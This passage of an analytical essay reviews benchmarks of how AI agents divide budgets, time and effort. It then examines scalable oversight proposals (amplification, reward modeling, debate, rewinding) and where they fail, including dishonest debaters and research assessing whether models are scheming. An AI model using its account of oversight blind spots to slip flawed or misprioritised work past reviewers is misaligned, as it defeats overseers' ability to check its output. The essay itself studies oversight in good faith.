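The computed allocation uses hindsight, because it starts from a record of which problems the model can solve and how much of the budget each one takes. A model reading six new problems doesn't have that record. The computed allocation also benefits from luck in the record. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time at either of two budget levels. After five runs at each, the higher of the two recorded rates will average 52%, and the computed allocation will tend to use that level. It would therefore win most of the 72 comparisons even against a very good planner, so the size of the gaps matters more than the number of wins. Wang and colleagues describe the gap as possible headroom, which a model is not guaranteed to reach in a real contest.

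The figures are also inconsistent with the description of the method. According to that description, the level that uses the least budget takes a quarter of the tight one, so without tools the computed allocation can include at most four problems. Yet three of the 18 computed scores for this setting are above four, with a maximum of 4.30. The excess is small, but it is a reason not to treat individual gaps as exact.

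Distraction from seeing six problems in one prompt probably explains little of the gap. To separate this effect from the budget's, Wang and colleagues showed two of the models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, with a generous allowance. Success fell by 1.1 percentage points on average compared with seeing the problem alone, and by 8.3 points in the worst case. Over six problems, the average loss adds up to less than a tenth of a correct answer. Long prompts might do more harm when the budget is tight, which the check did not cover.

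Some failures have nothing to do with how an agent divides its budget. In another contest, DeepSeek-Chat misread the rule in a short programming problem and wrote a wrong program. It used about 320 tokens on the problem, which it had solved alone in 173, and finished with two thirds of its budget unused.

The best reply to the objection about hindsight is an experiment with fixed rules, which use no hindsight. One rule required the agent to take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. A stricter version also limited repeated checks of an unchanged answer. Wang and colleagues tried both rules on three models with tools and tight budgets, and at least one rule improved the score in six of nine cases. That count alone is not evidence that the rules help, because if both rules and the model's own method were equally good, one of the rules would still score highest two thirds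 of the time, or in six of nine cases.

In programming, however, both rules helped all three models, and by a lot:

| Model | Own allocation | Every problem first | With limit on checks | Computed allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |

The simpler rule recovered 65% of the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 48% for GLM-5.2 and 28% for Hy-3. In one contest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its own spent six of its seven actions on the first two problems and solved two problems in all. Under the stricter rule, it spread the seven actions over all six problems and solved four. The recovered part of the gap was clearly avoidable, since a rule that uses no information about the problems could recover it.

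In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the rules helped some models and hurt others. Wang and colleagues suggest that programming gives better feedback, because an agent can compile and test a program to see whether more effort will help. A simpler explanation is that the agents had almost nothing to schedule in the other subjects. Under tight budgets, these three models had seven or eight actions in programming but only two or three in the other subjects, and a rule about when to return to a problem can hardly matter to an agent with two actions.

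The evidence is therefore strong that these models divided their actions badly in programming contests, but it is less clear how badly they did elsewhere. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and stronger models have appeared since. Wang and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's general capability and its gap, but they had capability scores for only five models, so they could have missed a substantial relation.

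### Travel plans with one thing wrong

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like misprioritization on a large scale. Models had to plan multi-day trips with minute-by-minute schedules and a limit on total cost. The leading model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 85.8 out of 100 for meeting the requirements, but only 35.0% of its plans were entirely correct.

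Most of this difference is arithmetic. A plan has to pass eight groups of checks on whether it is feasible, covering such things as routes, opening hours and costs, and it has to satisfy all of the traveller's own requests. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the groups on average and satisfied the requests in 83.3% of plans. If these results were independent, the share of plans that pass everything would be

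0.885⁸ × 0.833 ≈ 31%,

which is slightly below the actual figure.

These failures also differ from bad prioritization because they break rules that can be checked, such as staying within the budget or not sending the traveller to a closed museum. The scoring would not detect bad priorities, since a feasible trip that satisfied every stated request would get full marks even if the traveller would much rather have divided the days differently.

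The benchmark's shopping tasks come closer to testing this. Only one basket counts as correct, and with coupons a more expensive item can lower the total bill, so choosing the cheapest version of each item separately may give the wrong basket. GPT-5.2 found 84.8% of the right products but got the whole basket right only 54.2% of the time. However, the score does not show whether a basket was wrong because the agent combined items badly or because it made a simpler mistake, such as choosing a shirt in the wrong size.

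Newer models do much better on whole plans. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.5% of travel plans fully right on the official leaderboard, which the Alibaba team behind the test updated in March (Qwen, 2026). Its score for requirements was 83.2, a little lower than GPT-5.2's. If its errors had been independent, only about 24% of its plans would have been fully right, so the errors must have been concentrated in fewer plans. The average score for requirements is a poor guide to how many plans a traveller could use.

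### Code that the agent will have to extend

An hour spent tidying a program adds nothing a user can see today but may save several hours when the requirements change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tests how agents handle this tradeoff between present and later work, using 36 programming problems divided into a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the conversation that produced it. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add, in order, support for two more languages, search by grammatical structure, automatic corrections, and support for three more languages. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has a lot to rewrite.

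Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. Each function counts as

(number of independent paths through it) × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the fraction of the total that belongs to functions with more than ten paths.

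Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, adding a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing one helper for all of them. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem. None of the 15 models got through any problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier stages, at 14.8% of the stages. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard also ranks GPT-5.5 first, at 14.3%.

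People's code also erodes, but less than the agents' code does. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 public Python projects, and it rose over time in 53% of those projects. The comparison is rough because a stage that adds a major feature involves a different amount of work than the interval between two sampled versions of a mature project.

Is this a bad allocation of effort between the present and the future? The standard prompt told agents only to solve the current problem and keep track of the software they relied on. Nothing in it asked them to prepare for later stages, so the decay may partly reflect what they understood the principal to want. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid:

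| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages fully passed | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The code was much cleaner from the start, but it still got worse from stage to stage for every model except GPT-5.4. A prompt that made agents write a plan first had a similar but weaker effect on quality.

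More surprisingly, cleaner code did not help the agents pass later stages, and the share of stages they passed stayed the same or fell. For GPT-5.5 the fall was 11 stages out of 196, and one early mistake can spoil several later stages, so some of it may be chance. Tidying may also help only over dozens of changes, while these problems have between three and eight. The experiment shows convincingly that agents let their code decay, but not that they would have done better on these problems by working harder to prevent it.

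### Learning when to think longer

An agent also has to decide how long to think before each step. More thought may prevent a mistake that would take several steps to repair, but it uses up tokens that later steps may need. In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to make this choice. In the memory tasks they tested it on, the agent has 8,192 tokens for up to twenty steps, and its thinking at each step is limited to either 128 or 1,024 tokens. If it uses all twenty steps, it has enough tokens for the longer limit at only six of them.

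The training works by comparing pairs of runs:

1. Stop the agent at some point in a task and copy the whole situation, including the remaining budget.
2. Let one copy think briefly about the next step and the other think at length, then let both continue under the same policy until the task ends.
3. Record the difference in the quality of the final result and in the total processing.
4. Train the program to predict these differences from what the agent can see before it chooses.

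In use, the program makes the choice without running both versions. It calculates

Q + λG − p₁O − p₂H

and chooses long thinking if the result is not negative. Q is the predicted gain in quality, G the predicted saving in later processing, and λ the weight on that saving. O measures how large the extra thinking is relative to the remaining budget, and H how far the agent would then fall short of even brief thinking at every later step. With 2,048 tokens and eleven steps left, for example, a long step would leave 1,024 tokens, while ten short ones need 1,280. The program learns p₁ and p₂, which act like the common price of an hour in the hospital example.

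Yan and colleagues compared this with the same agent always thinking briefly or always at length. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Task | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, labelled entries | 74.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| Memory, search by similarity | 71.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Memory, running summary | 79.4 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| Programming | 68.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| Customer service | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
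| Mathematics | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

PORA usually did about as well as always thinking at length, or somewhat better, and in programming it used half the tokens. The improvement in customer service was one conversation out of 40. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the training results so that they no longer matched the situations, success in programming fell to 65.9%, which suggests that PORA had learned something about when thinking helps.

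PORA beat the best existing method on the first memory task by 32.9 percentage points, but the same agent with its thinking fixed at a short length beat that method by 29.7 points. Nearly all of the advantage therefore came from features of the agent other than how it allocated thinking.

The program also had little training data. For the memory tasks, it learned from at most 24 pairs of runs, and each run was done only once. The main tests used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, which are far less capable than the leading systems. Yan and colleagues tried some other models on the memory tasks and found smaller differences between the ways of allocating thought.

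### When a tool is worth building

A reusable tool takes effort to build and is worth building only if similar tasks return. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a stream of 60 tasks of eight types and let them build tools for only three types. Once a model had built a tool, every task of that type earned a point, including the current one. Three types were common, each making up about 28% of the stream on average, and five were rare, at 3% each, but the models were not told this. At least one rare type always appeared among the first three tasks, so a model that built tools immediately would use at least one of its three on a rare type.

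Wang and Xu presented the same 24 streams in four ways, from an abstract game to real programming. The table gives the share of choices that a model made the first time it saw a type, without waiting to see whether the type came back:

| What the model had to do | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or pass coloured balls | 28% | 15% | 4% | 24% |
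| Claim or skip a type of numerical problem | 33% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Claim a type by submitting code that did not affect the score | 99% | 85% | 92% | 39% |
| Build a working script | 100% | 88% | 99% | 100% |

The models delayed committing in the abstract game with coloured balls but committed early when they had to write code. In the game, Opus wrote that it was too early to commit, but in the coding task it started writing a script for the first problem.

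Building at first sight is a better policy than the table suggests. Wang and Xu calculate that, if every mix of the eight types is equally likely, an agent's expected score is 36.7 points if it builds at first sight and 37.0 if it waits for a type to appear twice. The difference on the actual streams is much larger, 34.6 against 43.0, because Wang and Xu designed them to reward waiting, which the models could not have inferred.

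The inconsistency is harder to excuse, because the value of waiting is the same in the first three versions, yet three of the four models abandoned their policy on the same kinds of problem when they had to write code. In a further test, Wang and Xu announced a charge for each choice and varied it. The models responded to it when the choice was abstract but not when it required code. GPT-5.6 Sol's change of policy in the last version is harder to interpret, because that version differs in more ways: a script can fail, and a model may try to answer by hand. Both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, and newer models may behave differently.

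Training on the abstract game did not solve the problem. Wang and Xu trained an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, until its share of first-sight choices with coloured balls fell from 74% to 6%. This change carried over to coins in a treasure chest and arrows in a quiver, but not to numerical problems, even when the model only had to claim or skip them.

Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide which tools to build and another build them, because models choose more patiently when they do not have to write the code themselves. Wang and Xu have not yet tested this arrangement.

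## Approving a task by approving its parts

Several well-known proposals for supervising long AI tasks rely on task decomposition, in which people judge small pieces with help from AI systems, then combine those judgments into a judgment of the whole. The proposals are meant to catch wrong answers. Whether they would also catch a bad allocation of time, such as the hospital's 90 hours of polish and 10 of safety testing, depends mostly on how the judgments are combined.

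### Amplification, reward modeling and debate

The three main proposals all date from 2018. In *iterated amplification*, proposed by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of an AI model and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answers by itself. The person moves on to harder questions with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

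In *recursive reward modeling*, from Jan Leike and colleagues, a reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate new work. Developers use these predictions to train an agent. When the work is too hard for people to rate unaided, they get help from agents trained the same way on easier tasks. To rate the dosing software, the hospital might use one agent to summarise test results and another to look for security holes.

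Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. One supports its answer with several claims, and the other attacks the claim it thinks is weakest. The first has to defend that claim with smaller ones, and so on until they disagree about something the judge can check directly. The judge follows only one path through the argument, but a debater who makes a false claim anywhere should expect the opponent to attack it.

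Most of the evidence about these methods comes from theory and small experiments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence that debate helps weaker AI judges check the answers of other models. It also mentions a related method in mathematical training, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

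### The argument they share

The proposals differ in who splits the task and who checks the pieces, but the case for trusting the result has the same form each time:

1. The task splits into parts that somebody can judge reliably.
2. What the parts pass upward contains everything that a judgment of the whole requires.
3. Whoever combines the parts judges their balance reliably.

If all this is true at every level, the judgment of the whole is reliable too.

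The first premise can hold even when the allocation is bad, since three careful reviewers could each correctly approve one part of the 90/40/10 software. The second premise fails if the reviewers report only "approved", because they would report the same for every division of hours that meets the checks. If they also report the hours, the person at the top can see the division, but still needs to know what another hour would add to each part and how much the hospital would value it.

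The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Splitting the task has made every other judgment smaller, but the balance between polish and testing belongs to neither subtask, so it stays with the person who combines them. A deep tree has many such people. The office task that Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed had 53 goals, 29 of them at the bottom. Each of the other 24 was a point where parts had to be combined and could be combined badly.

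### Summarising books from the bottom up

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, gave the approach an early test on a realistic task. Their team at OpenAI wanted to train a model to summarise whole novels. Asking people to read an entire book before giving feedback would have cost over 50 times as much per example, and the model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. They therefore built each summary as a tree:

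1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gives about 200 passages for an average book.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. It joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together and summarises the result.
4. It continues in the same way, with up to eight summaries at a time, until only one is left.

At each step the model also received earlier summaries from the same level as context. Paid reviewers wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the team trained the model on both the samples and the comparisons.

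The reviewers judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step. Higher up the tree, this text was a set of summaries, and the reviewers did not consult the book. Training also rewarded each step separately, so the model got no reward at one step for helping a later one.

Wu and colleagues told reviewers to treat a summary's length as a budget and to ask which of two summaries had used it better. But the summary of a passage containing a murder had the same 128-token limit as the summary of a passage about the weather. Reviewers couldn't move space from one to the other, so they could only judge how well each part used its own allotment.

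The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. The whole-book summaries also got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any of the separate steps.

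We would expect this if good parts can make a poor whole, but it isn't clean evidence of misallocation. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to mistakes that build up from level to level, which is compounding error. The standard also changed, because people who had read the book could mark a summary down for an omission that nobody further up the tree could have noticed.

Their samples for Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* look more like misplaced emphasis. The best summary from their main model starts with the 2008 election and leaves out Obama's childhood and marriage, which the best human summary covers at some length. A model trained only to imitate people's summaries did worse. Two of the eight sentences in its best summary are about a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, and neither explains who she is. She may well belong in a summary of the passage where she appears.

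### A theme that no chapter reports

Some failures come from passages that make no sense alone. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for "their hand", meaning for a dance, and the model's output described a marriage proposal. In a mystery novel, the importance of an early detail may become clear only at the end. These are problems for the first premise, because nobody can judge such a passage properly without the rest of the book.

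Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which every passage is clear. Small details scattered through a book may suggest growing love or resentment, and each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary even though the theme is prominent in the book as a whole.

Suppose a novel has twenty chapters. Each has five events, worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 to a reader who wants to understand the book, and one small sign of resentment between a couple, worth 2. A chapter summary has room for five points, so it should leave out the resentment, because including it would mean dropping an event worth at least 6. The book summary is written from the chapter summaries and also has room for five points. The chapter summaries contain 100 events, and the best five are worth 10 each, for a total of 50. But the resentment runs through all twenty chapters, so as a single point it is worth 20 × 2 = 40.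 A book summary that included it with four of the best events would be worth 80.

Every summary in this tree is the best possible summary of its source text, yet the result still loses three eighths of the available value. The person at the top can't correct this because nothing that reaches them mentions resentment. The example assumes that small signs add up, but this is reasonable because a theme is roughly an accumulation of small signs.

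Wu and colleagues also ran a test that roughly shows how much information is lost from one level of summaries to the next. They had another model answer questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries. Its answers scored 21.0 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct answers when it used the summaries one level below the top, and 18.5 when it used the final summary. The final summary naturally holds less because it is shorter, but it is the text that the person at the top has to judge.

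Later models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need a tree to read it, but their summaries can still get the emphasis wrong. In 2024, researchers led by Yekyung Kim asked people who had read 26 recent books to check language models' summaries of them. They found that the summaries systematically gave too much weight to events near the end, which a summary can do even if every statement in it is true.

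### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought, a non-profit that studied AI alignment, spent several years testing whether people can reason by dividing the work into parts. It called this factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks".

In one experiment, Ought (2020) used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. In either case, the expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. At least four judges assessed each step of this argument without seeing the other steps or the review. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed, so approving all the parts meant approving the whole.

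Of the 49 arguments, 24 were for true claims and 25 were for false ones. After Ought fitted the pass mark to the data, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and only one of the false ones. This was better than guessing, while judges who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. But judges disagreed a lot, and under two other pass marks that Ought tried, only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

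Ought then looked at nine false claims that judges had accepted under one of the settings. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that a crucial piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the review discusses the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and the reaction to it, and that Ebert is excited that the film is spreading. None of them established that the political statement pleased Ebert. What pleased him was the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotations from the review, so they couldn't tell the judge that the argument was missing evidence.

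A neglected part of a task is hard to spot for the same reason. A reviewer looks at the work in front of them and can easily miss the hours of testing that nobody did.

The method also rejected true claims when the evidence was spread thinly. Ought gives the example of a paragraph about a woman who puts up with a racist, a traffic jam and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. As in the resentment problem, no single part gives much evidence, here about whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable. Ought thought larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words would help, but had not yet tried either.

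### Asking the tree how to divide the work

Defenders of decomposition can reasonably reply that the tree isn't limited to questions about the parts. The person at the top can also ask whether the next ten hours would be better spent on testing or polish, and pass that question down like any other. Some defenders had something like this in mind early on. Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, wrote that fuller "meta-reasoning trees" were on its roadmap.

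Wu and colleagues describe a general procedure that would suit this well, though they did not use it for the books. The model decides whether to split a task and requests subtasks one at a time, so that each can depend on the results of the last. It could order five hours of safety testing, look at the results and then decide whether to order more.

Deciding how to spend the next ten hours takes more information than judging quality. Somebody has to know how many hours are left and, as in Kornai and Liptak's planning scheme, what a little more time would add to each part. Those figures are forecasts of work not yet done, and an hour of testing may find nothing or may find a fatal error. They also have to be on one scale. The agents in charge of polish and testing may both sincerely report that more time would be "very useful", but nobody can tell from the two reports which would be more useful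 to the hospital. To compare them, either the hospital's priorities have to be passed down the tree or the details of the work have to be passed up.

Asking also takes time, but even time-consuming questions are worth asking if the answers are roughly right and come early enough. Suppose the person at the top asks about each of the three parts fourteen times, and each answer takes half an hour. That uses 21 of the 140 hours. The best division of the other 119 is worth 40.8, which is less than the 44.3 available without any questions but far more than the 31.6 from 90/40/10.

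The reply doesn't cover questions that nobody thinks to ask. If someone asked how much resentment each of the twenty chapters contained, the answers would add up to 40 and the theme would come first in the summary. But the person writing that summary has no reason to ask about resentment. Wu and colleagues accept that learning how to split a book may not solve this. They also say they would have liked to let reviewers consult the original text, but gave this up mainly because their models could read so little at once. A reviewer who opened a few chapters might well notice the theme, but would have to do some of the reading that the tree was supposed to save.

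### Doubts about splitting problems at all

In late 2018 Ought also ran a relay in which volunteers worked on mathematical programming problems for ten minutes each, then handed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem before. 103 people spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one of these players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90. In the longest chain, one wrong line of code was still there after 41 people, none of whom had time to find it. The organisers warned that the players were inexperienced and that they had made no rigorous comparison with solo work.

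John Wentworth thought the result was entirely predictable. In a deliberately one-sided post from August 2022, he argued that anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people knows how badly people split up intellectual work. A business owner who needs a contract knows what it should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law, but together they will usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert. He accepted that some problems, such as assembling a car, split well. But a plan to make AI safe by decomposition has to split every problem that comes up, and a single problem that can't be split may be enough to ruin the plan.

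Wentworth also pointed out a danger that affects what gets emphasized. Someone far down a very large tree may answer by saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is striking enough, each level passes it on, whether or not it is true or important. This process selects messages for how well they attract attention, and it can happen even if nobody in the tree has bad intentions.

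An engineer in the same discussion had found that the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, and the best solution to a chip problem was sometimes to find out that the customer's requirements weren't what everyone had thought. The team needed people who understood several parts, because the best fix was often in a part that the person with the problem wasn't working on.

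Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had also expected the relay to go badly, but was more hopeful about AI systems because copies of one model have less reason to play office politics. Developers also need to work out a good way of cooperating only once, and every copy can then follow it, whereas a company has to train each new employee. In theory, a tree in which everyone asks two questions reaches 2¹⁰⁰ members after a hundred rounds of training, so it could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation and wanted somebody to test it, but saw no reason to expect bureaucracies to improve with size when they usually get worse.

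Shah's point about cooperation is most relevant to allocation. A shared procedure could require every copy to report how many hours it used and how much a few more would help. People in real companies seldom report this honestly or on a common scale. Wentworth's examples are mostly about producing something, whereas an overseer only has to judge it. A group that could never write a good contract might still recognise a bad one. But Ought's film experiment tested judging, and its results were mixed.

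### Correct research, wrong conclusion

AI companies increasingly use AI agents for research, including research on whether the next generation of AI systems will be safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, examines what could go wrong even if the agents are honest. In the paper, the end product of this research is an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

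They distinguish two kinds of failure. Reviewers may miss errors in individual pieces of research, or someone may wrongly combine pieces that are all correct within their stated uncertainty. For example, an agent might produce ten papers that each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers, as with the five studies that shared patient records. A reviewer who reads one paper can't tell how many others depend on its assumptions. Choosing a few key papers makes them easier to combine, but then the conclusion depends on whether the agent chose the right ones.

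In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research, including dividing resources among directions, as another important task that is hard to supervise. Such tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. The paper cites whole fields that spent enormous effort on unproductive ideas, and nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the aether, an invisible medium for light waves, without evidence for it. Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake, but a company that releases a dangerous system based on a mistaken assessment may not get a chance to correct it.

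Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the existing oversight proposals would solve this problem. Some of the smaller questions still require judgment, such as how far the results of an experiment on a model built to have a particular flaw apply to another model. Experts disagree about such questions, but the proposals assume that one person can answer each of them correctly. The proposals also lack a good way to combine answers that are probabilities and depend on one another. These problems cast doubt on the first and third premises of the shared argument. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful as long as the smaller questions are easier than the original one, but they consider it an open question how often that is true.

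Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He argues that much of this research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. That record is more reassuring about single papers than about how a field divides its effort, since competent scientists can review one another's papers carefully for decades while their field pursues the wrong question.

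Trusting every AI research paper a little less doesn't correct for an assumption the papers share. If ten papers would all fail together, a reader who counts them as five is still counting too many. This weakens another reply, which is that people will know AI research contains undetected errors and trust it less, so the main harm will be slow progress rather than false confidence. That seems right as a prediction about cautious readers, but even they could remain overconfident in results that share an assumption.

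Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments, one of which would test the second premise almost directly. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those papers alone. Better predictions would mean that less was lost in the condensing. The test would reward faithful condensation, but it would also preserve the priorities of the original research. If nobody had studied an important question, the new papers could omit it and still get a perfect score.

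### Newer protocols

Recent theoretical work has made debate more reliable. An old problem is that a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that the opponent can't find in a reasonable time. Li and colleagues address this by restricting the kind of argument a debater may use. Alice, the debater who defends the work, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the critic, either disputes one of them or objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

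In one example, a claim counts as true if most published papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cites. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one of her cited papers at random. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object to this, and she loses.

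The chances multiply over several levels. With three levels, Bob finds a false claim at least once in 4³ = 64 attempts on average, so 200 attempts would find one about 96% of the time. Checking everything would mean checking 99³ claims, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking for verdicts can do fundamentally better on these problems.

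Alice and Bob have to agree at the start on a rule for inferring the large claim from the small ones. The theory assumes that this rule is right, so the protocol doesn't test the third premise. If the rule is that software is good when polish, features and testing each pass, an honest debate will lead to the conclusion that the 90/40/10 software is good.

A different rule could bring the allocation into the debate. Alice could use Nisan and Segal's way of checking an allocation: name a price and claim, for each of the three parts, that its hours are right at that price. No price supports 90/40/10, so at least one of her claims would be false, and Bob would have at least a one in three chance of picking a false one by guessing. She can't very well claim instead that every other division is worse, since one exception would refute her and Bob could object that the argument is too sensitive.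 Using a price works only if the task meets the conditions for a common price, and the judge would still need to know what the hospital thinks an hour of testing is worth.

Debate also assumes that one of the two systems argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption by letting the overseer save an AI model's state and restore it later. The overseer asks the model a question, rewinds it and asks another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because it doesn't remember the first. In a test with a simple image classifier as the judge, the overseer needed a median of about 76 of the judge's answers to check computations that used as many as 67 million of them.

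The method works when a small share of wrong answers would not change a computation's result. A wrong result then requires many wrong answers, and a random sample will probably include one. This suits conclusions that rest on broad evidence, but not the hospital's twenty-page report, because the decision to switch the software on may depend on the one sentence about infant doses. And when the only problem with a task is its priorities, a sample of any size may contain only correct answers.

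## How an overseer can find a bad allocation

An overseer who suspects that a task has the wrong priorities needs to find only one reallocation that improves the result. Moving one hour from polish to safety testing adds 0.41 to the value of the 90/40/10 software, which proves that the allocation was bad even if nobody knows the best one. Proving that an allocation is good is much harder, because it means showing that no reallocation would do better. For example, the hospital's 140 hours can be divided in 6,215 other ways that pass all three checks.

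The overseer has far less to check if the task is separable and every part has diminishing returns. In that case, if a very different division were better than the current one, a small move towards it would also be an improvement. So if no small move helps, no large one does either, and equal marginal values are enough to show that the division is the best. For 10/40/90, the overseer can check the six ways of moving one hour from one part to another and, on finding that each loses a little, doesn't need to check any other division.

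Without those conditions, a plan can be bad even if no small change would improve it. For example, a plan that lacks both the infant-dosing feature and its tests will look fine to an overseer who considers adding them only one at a time.

### A running ledger

The simplest aid is a ledger that records how much of each shared total every part has used. The entries must be honest and in units that can be added together. Even a correctly added total may not be sensible, as with the census's privacy losses. For the 90/40/10 software, the ledger would show that polish took 64% of the hours and safety testing 7%. Many people would object to that split immediately, but the overseer can't tell whether it is wrong without knowing the hospital's priorities.

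But the overseer can use the figures to ask the hospital whether it really cares three times as much about polish as about safety testing, as this division implies. Someone who could not have said in advance how much weight to give each may find that question easy to answer.

A ledger is most useful while there are still hours left to reallocate. Suppose the agent does all the polish first. If the overseer checks the ledger after 50 hours, the best use of the remaining 90 can still bring the total value to 41.3. After 90 hours of polish, the highest possible total is 35.0. If the overseer checks only at the end, they can use the ledger to explain the final total of 31.6 but can no longer raise it.

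The method misses imbalances within a single heading. If the agent spends thirty hours testing fonts and colours and records them as "testing", the record looks better balanced than the software is. A ledger also omits work that nobody thought to start.

### When totals mislead

Totals can mislead even if every entry is correct. For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues went through the figures by department and reported in 1975 that the gap largely disappeared. Taken together, the departments slightly favoured women. These are the six largest:

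| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women did better than men in four of the six departments and only slightly worse in the other two, yet they did much worse overall. Over half the men applied to A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. If the women had spread their applications as the men did, and each department had admitted women at the rate in the table, just over half of them would have got in. (That estimate leans heavily on the 133 women who did apply to A and B.)

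An overseer who sees a striking total should examine the parts that make it up. If a ledger shows that one agent takes twice as long per repair as another, the slower agent may have had harder repairs.

But even if every department admitted applicants fairly, the departmental figures don't show whether the university divided places and money sensibly among its fields. Each department chose among its own applicants, and none decided how many places or how much money the others had. Bickel and colleagues remarked that women tended to end up in fields that were more crowded and less well funded.

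### Ten per cent more or less

A ledger shows what each part used but not what the hours were worth. To find out, the overseer can ask whoever is responsible for each part what they would do with 10% more time, and what they would give up with 10% less. For the 90/40/10 software, accurate answers would look like this:

| Part | Hours | Value added by 10% more | Value lost with 10% less | Value added per extra hour |
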